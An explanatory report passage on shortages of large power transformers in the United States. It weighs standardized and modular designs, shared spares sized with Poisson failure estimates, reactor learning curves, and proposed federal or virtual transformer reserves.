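The unit can carry up to 100 MVA with full cooling, just enough to count as a large power transformer. Its highest load in the first months was 41 MVA, so the trial did not test it near its limit. In an earlier presentation with the same title, Ndiaye (2019) had originally proposed a more ambitious unit, rated at 230 kV with an impedance range of 4 to 18 percent. The project cost nearly $3 million, of which the Energy Department paid $2.4 million, but the total included research as well as the transformer, so it is a poor guide to the price of a second one.

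Other engineers have proposed building large transformers from modules. Twelve module designs, two types in six sizes each, would cover ratings from 100 to 600 MVA and voltages from 69 to 500 kV. A utility could then replace one failed module instead of the whole transformer.

### The price of flexibility

A transformer designed to fit many sites is rarely the best choice for a particular site. GE aimed to keep its flexible unit within 120 percent of the size and weight of a conventional one and above 99.5 percent efficiency. At 99.5 percent efficiency, a unit carrying a 60 MW load would lose 180 kW more than a 99.8 percent efficient one, which would cost about $79,000 a year.

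Using standard sizes also adds cost. A transformer's weight rises with roughly the three-quarters power of its rating, so a buyer who needs 180 MVA but takes a standard 250 MVA unit pays for about 28 percent more material. If the price rises in proportion, a $5 million transformer becomes a $6.4 million one. An AI developer could easily pay the extra $1.4 million, but a utility would have to justify it to its regulator.

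Utility officials raise a more serious objection in GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023). They say standardizing transformers would be very expensive and could mean rebuilding parts of the grid. This is convincing for old substations, where each replacement has to fit what is already there, but much less so for a new campus, which has no old foundations or neighboring transformers to match. New data center substations are therefore probably the easiest place to start standardizing.

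### Repeating whole substations and reactors

A developer with several campuses can standardize without waiting for the rest of the industry. Four 500 MW campuses built to the Argonne design would need 12 working 250 MVA transformers and four spares. If all 16 are identical, ordering them before knowing which campus will get its permits first is much less risky, because the developer can send each one to whichever site is ready.

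The developer could also buy fewer spares. If 1 percent of the transformers fail each year and a replacement takes two and a half years to arrive, one shared spare would be enough for all 12 about 96 percent of the time. But an installed spare can take over almost at once, while a shared one has to be transported to the campus. The campus would run at part load until it arrived.

With reactors, repetition mainly saves labor and mistakes. Engineers often describe learning as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time the number of completed units doubles:

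cost of unit n = cost of the first × (1 − learning rate)^(log₂ n)

At an assumed learning rate of 10 percent, ten reactors of one design would cost on average 20 percent less than the first. If a country instead built two reactors of each of five designs with the same starting cost, the average saving would be only 5 percent.

In practice, repeating reactor designs has not consistently lowered costs. South Korea repeated a few designs with the same builders and reported falling costs over several decades, though the figures come from its state-owned utility. France built 58 reactors in a few standard series, yet the later series cost more per kilowatt than the first. Costs can still rise under a standard design if wages, safety rules and reactor size change at the same time. At Vogtle, the second AP1000 reportedly cost about 20 percent less than the first, partly because some of the same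 crews moved from one to the other.

Crews can carry lessons from one reactor to the next only if the second starts late enough, which is a problem for the American plan to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Ten simultaneous projects would still share drawings and suppliers, but they would repeat more mistakes than staggered ones.

### Spares that utilities already hold

Most utilities that GAO interviewed keep some spare equipment. A "cold" spare sits in storage, and a "hot" one is connected to the grid but not needed in normal operation. Utilities can also move a transformer from a less important substation.

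Large spares are expensive to keep and to move. Utilities told GAO that a large transformer can cost as much as $10 million, and one paid more than $400,000 to move a unit about 275 miles by truck. In April 2023, the American electrical industry had only ten of the special rail cars that carry the largest transformers. The Congressional Research Service explains that regulators may also refuse to let a utility charge customers for equipment sitting in a warehouse, because it isn't "used and useful".

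Utilities can spread the cost of spare equipment by sharing it. The Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which the utilities' trade group launched in 2006, had about 50 members covering 70 percent of the US transmission grid by 2012. It is meant for recovery from a terrorist attack, so members can't use it to replace worn-out units or connect new customers. A regional program called RESTORE also covers storms and other disasters.

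In 2017, the Energy Department considered whether the government should own a reserve of spare equipment. It recommended relying on industry instead, through voluntary sharing and existing security standards. Grid Assurance (2017), a company that several utilities set up to store spares for paying subscribers, stood to gain from the recommendation and welcomed it, arguing that industry could add spares fastest.

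Small utilities benefit least from these arrangements. The department had recommended bringing more of them into sharing programs, but by 2023 GAO found that it had no plan to do so. It also had not completed a study of a transformer inventory that Congress had required by May 2022. Some small utilities asked for a federal stock of mobile substations, which arrive on trailers and could keep the power on until a permanent replacement came. Others suggested storing private spares on federal land or publishing a national list of spares. These ideas would cost less than a federal stock of large transformers, though a mobile substation usually can't replace the largest units.

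Pooling distribution transformers already works at some scale. United Utility Supply, a cooperative in Kentucky, keeps about 10,000 units in five places and shipped several hundred in the first few days after Hurricane Helene in 2024.

### How interchangeable designs shrink a reserve

Each failed transformer uses up a spare until the factory delivers a replacement. The average number of spares in use is therefore:

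spares in use = transformers in service × yearly failure rate × replacement time

If 1 percent of 1,000 transformers fail each year and a replacement takes two and a half years to arrive, an average of 25 will fail during that wait. The reserve has to be larger than 25 because some periods will have more failures than average. If failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of each possible number of failures can be calculated from the average.

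*Illustration: spares needed for 1,000 transformers so that each design has at least a 95% chance of having enough*

| Replacement time | Ten incompatible designs, 100 of each | One interchangeable design |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 50 (5 each) | 33 |
| 1 year | 30 (3 each) | 15 |

Interchangeability reduces the number of spares needed in the first case by 17, which saves $85 million at $5 million each. With ten designs, a utility that has run out of one type can't use spares of another. If all the equipment shares one design, any spare will fit, so fewer failures than expected in one place can offset more than expected elsewhere.

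The comparison understates how many spares the ten designs need, because the chance that all ten have enough at once is only about 65 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take seven spares for each design, or 70 in all. Shortening the replacement time to one year also cuts the single-design reserve by more than half.

Transformer failures aren't fully independent. A storm or a coordinated attack can destroy several transformers in a day, which might exhaust a reserve sized for ordinary failures. Standardization adds another risk, because a flaw in the only design would affect every unit in service and every spare. Using two or three designs from different manufacturers would limit that risk and keep most of the saving.

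### A stock to speed up growth

A reserve meant to replace failed transformers would barely shorten the wait for new ones. By the earlier estimate, the United States receives about 1,134 large transformers a year, so selling 33 spares to waiting customers would shorten the wait by a week and a half. Shortening it by six months would take 567 transformers, which would cost $2.8 billion. Once the government had sold them, the wait would grow again unless factories had expanded by then.

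Filling such a reserve now would lengthen waits for other buyers. At the factory in the earlier example, which makes 50 transformers a year, a new customer waits two and a half years. If the government orders 25 for a reserve, the next customer waits three years, and the 25 finished transformers go into storage while substations still need them. Industry representatives gave GAO the same warning about federal purchases in general.

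NIAC's 2024 proposal for a "virtual reserve" avoids this problem. The government would buy transformers only when falling orders pushed factory production below a set level. It would store them near ports, waterways or railways, then sell them when factories were at full capacity and waits became too long. The council wanted to limit the purchases to the most common types, which would also encourage buyers to standardize.

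*Illustration: a virtual reserve and a factory that can make 50 transformers a year*

| | Three slow years | Three busy years |
|---|---|---|
| Private orders a year | 30 | 60 |
| Government purchases or sales a year | Buys 10 | Sells 10 |
| Factory output a year | 40 | 50 |
| Reserve at the end | 30 | 0 |
| Queue at the end without a reserve | 0 | 30, or about 7 months |

The factory runs at 80 percent of capacity in the slow years instead of 60, so it can keep more of its trained winders. The government spends $150 million, which it may recover by selling when prices are high. It also risks storing models that nobody wants by the time demand returns. The proposal doesn't help buyers waiting in 2026, since factories are busy and the government would have no reason to buy.

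In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed a different version for distribution transformers as an option for Congress. The government would set a quota and buy the difference if the market fell short. If the quota were poorly chosen, the government could have to place extra orders during a shortage, for example when sales fell because factories had run out of core steel.

*The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* (Giamo, 2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, a reserve called SURGE. It would copy Project Vault, a $12 billion critical minerals reserve that the Trump administration announced in February with a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank. Utilities, data centers and manufacturers would pay a fee for access. They could draw equipment in an emergency, or for ordinary projects if they replaced what they took.

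The replacement rule would allow the same stock to speed up projects repeatedly. A developer could take a transformer immediately and order another to replace it. But if replacements take two and a half years to arrive, a stock of 100 transformers can support only about 40 withdrawals a year, while US demand is around 1,600 a year. Data centers could afford the fees more easily than small utilities, so the access rules would largely determine who benefited. Building up the first 100 would also make other buyers wait about a month longer.

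Congress has not gone as far as either plan. The House passed the Electric Supply Chain Act by 267 to 159 in December 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Moran unveils Electric Supply Chain Act*. The bill would have the Energy Department assess supply chains and recommend improvements, but it would not create a reserve. No federal stock of large transformers appears to exist as of December 2026.

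A government that wants more transformers before the next slump could instead commit to buying them from a factory not yet built. It might agree to buy 20 standard transformers a year for ten years and resell each one to a waiting utility or developer as soon as it is finished. The factory would have firm demand, and other factories' customers would keep their places in the queue. If demand collapsed, the government could keep the unsold transformers, costing $100 million a year, as the reserve.
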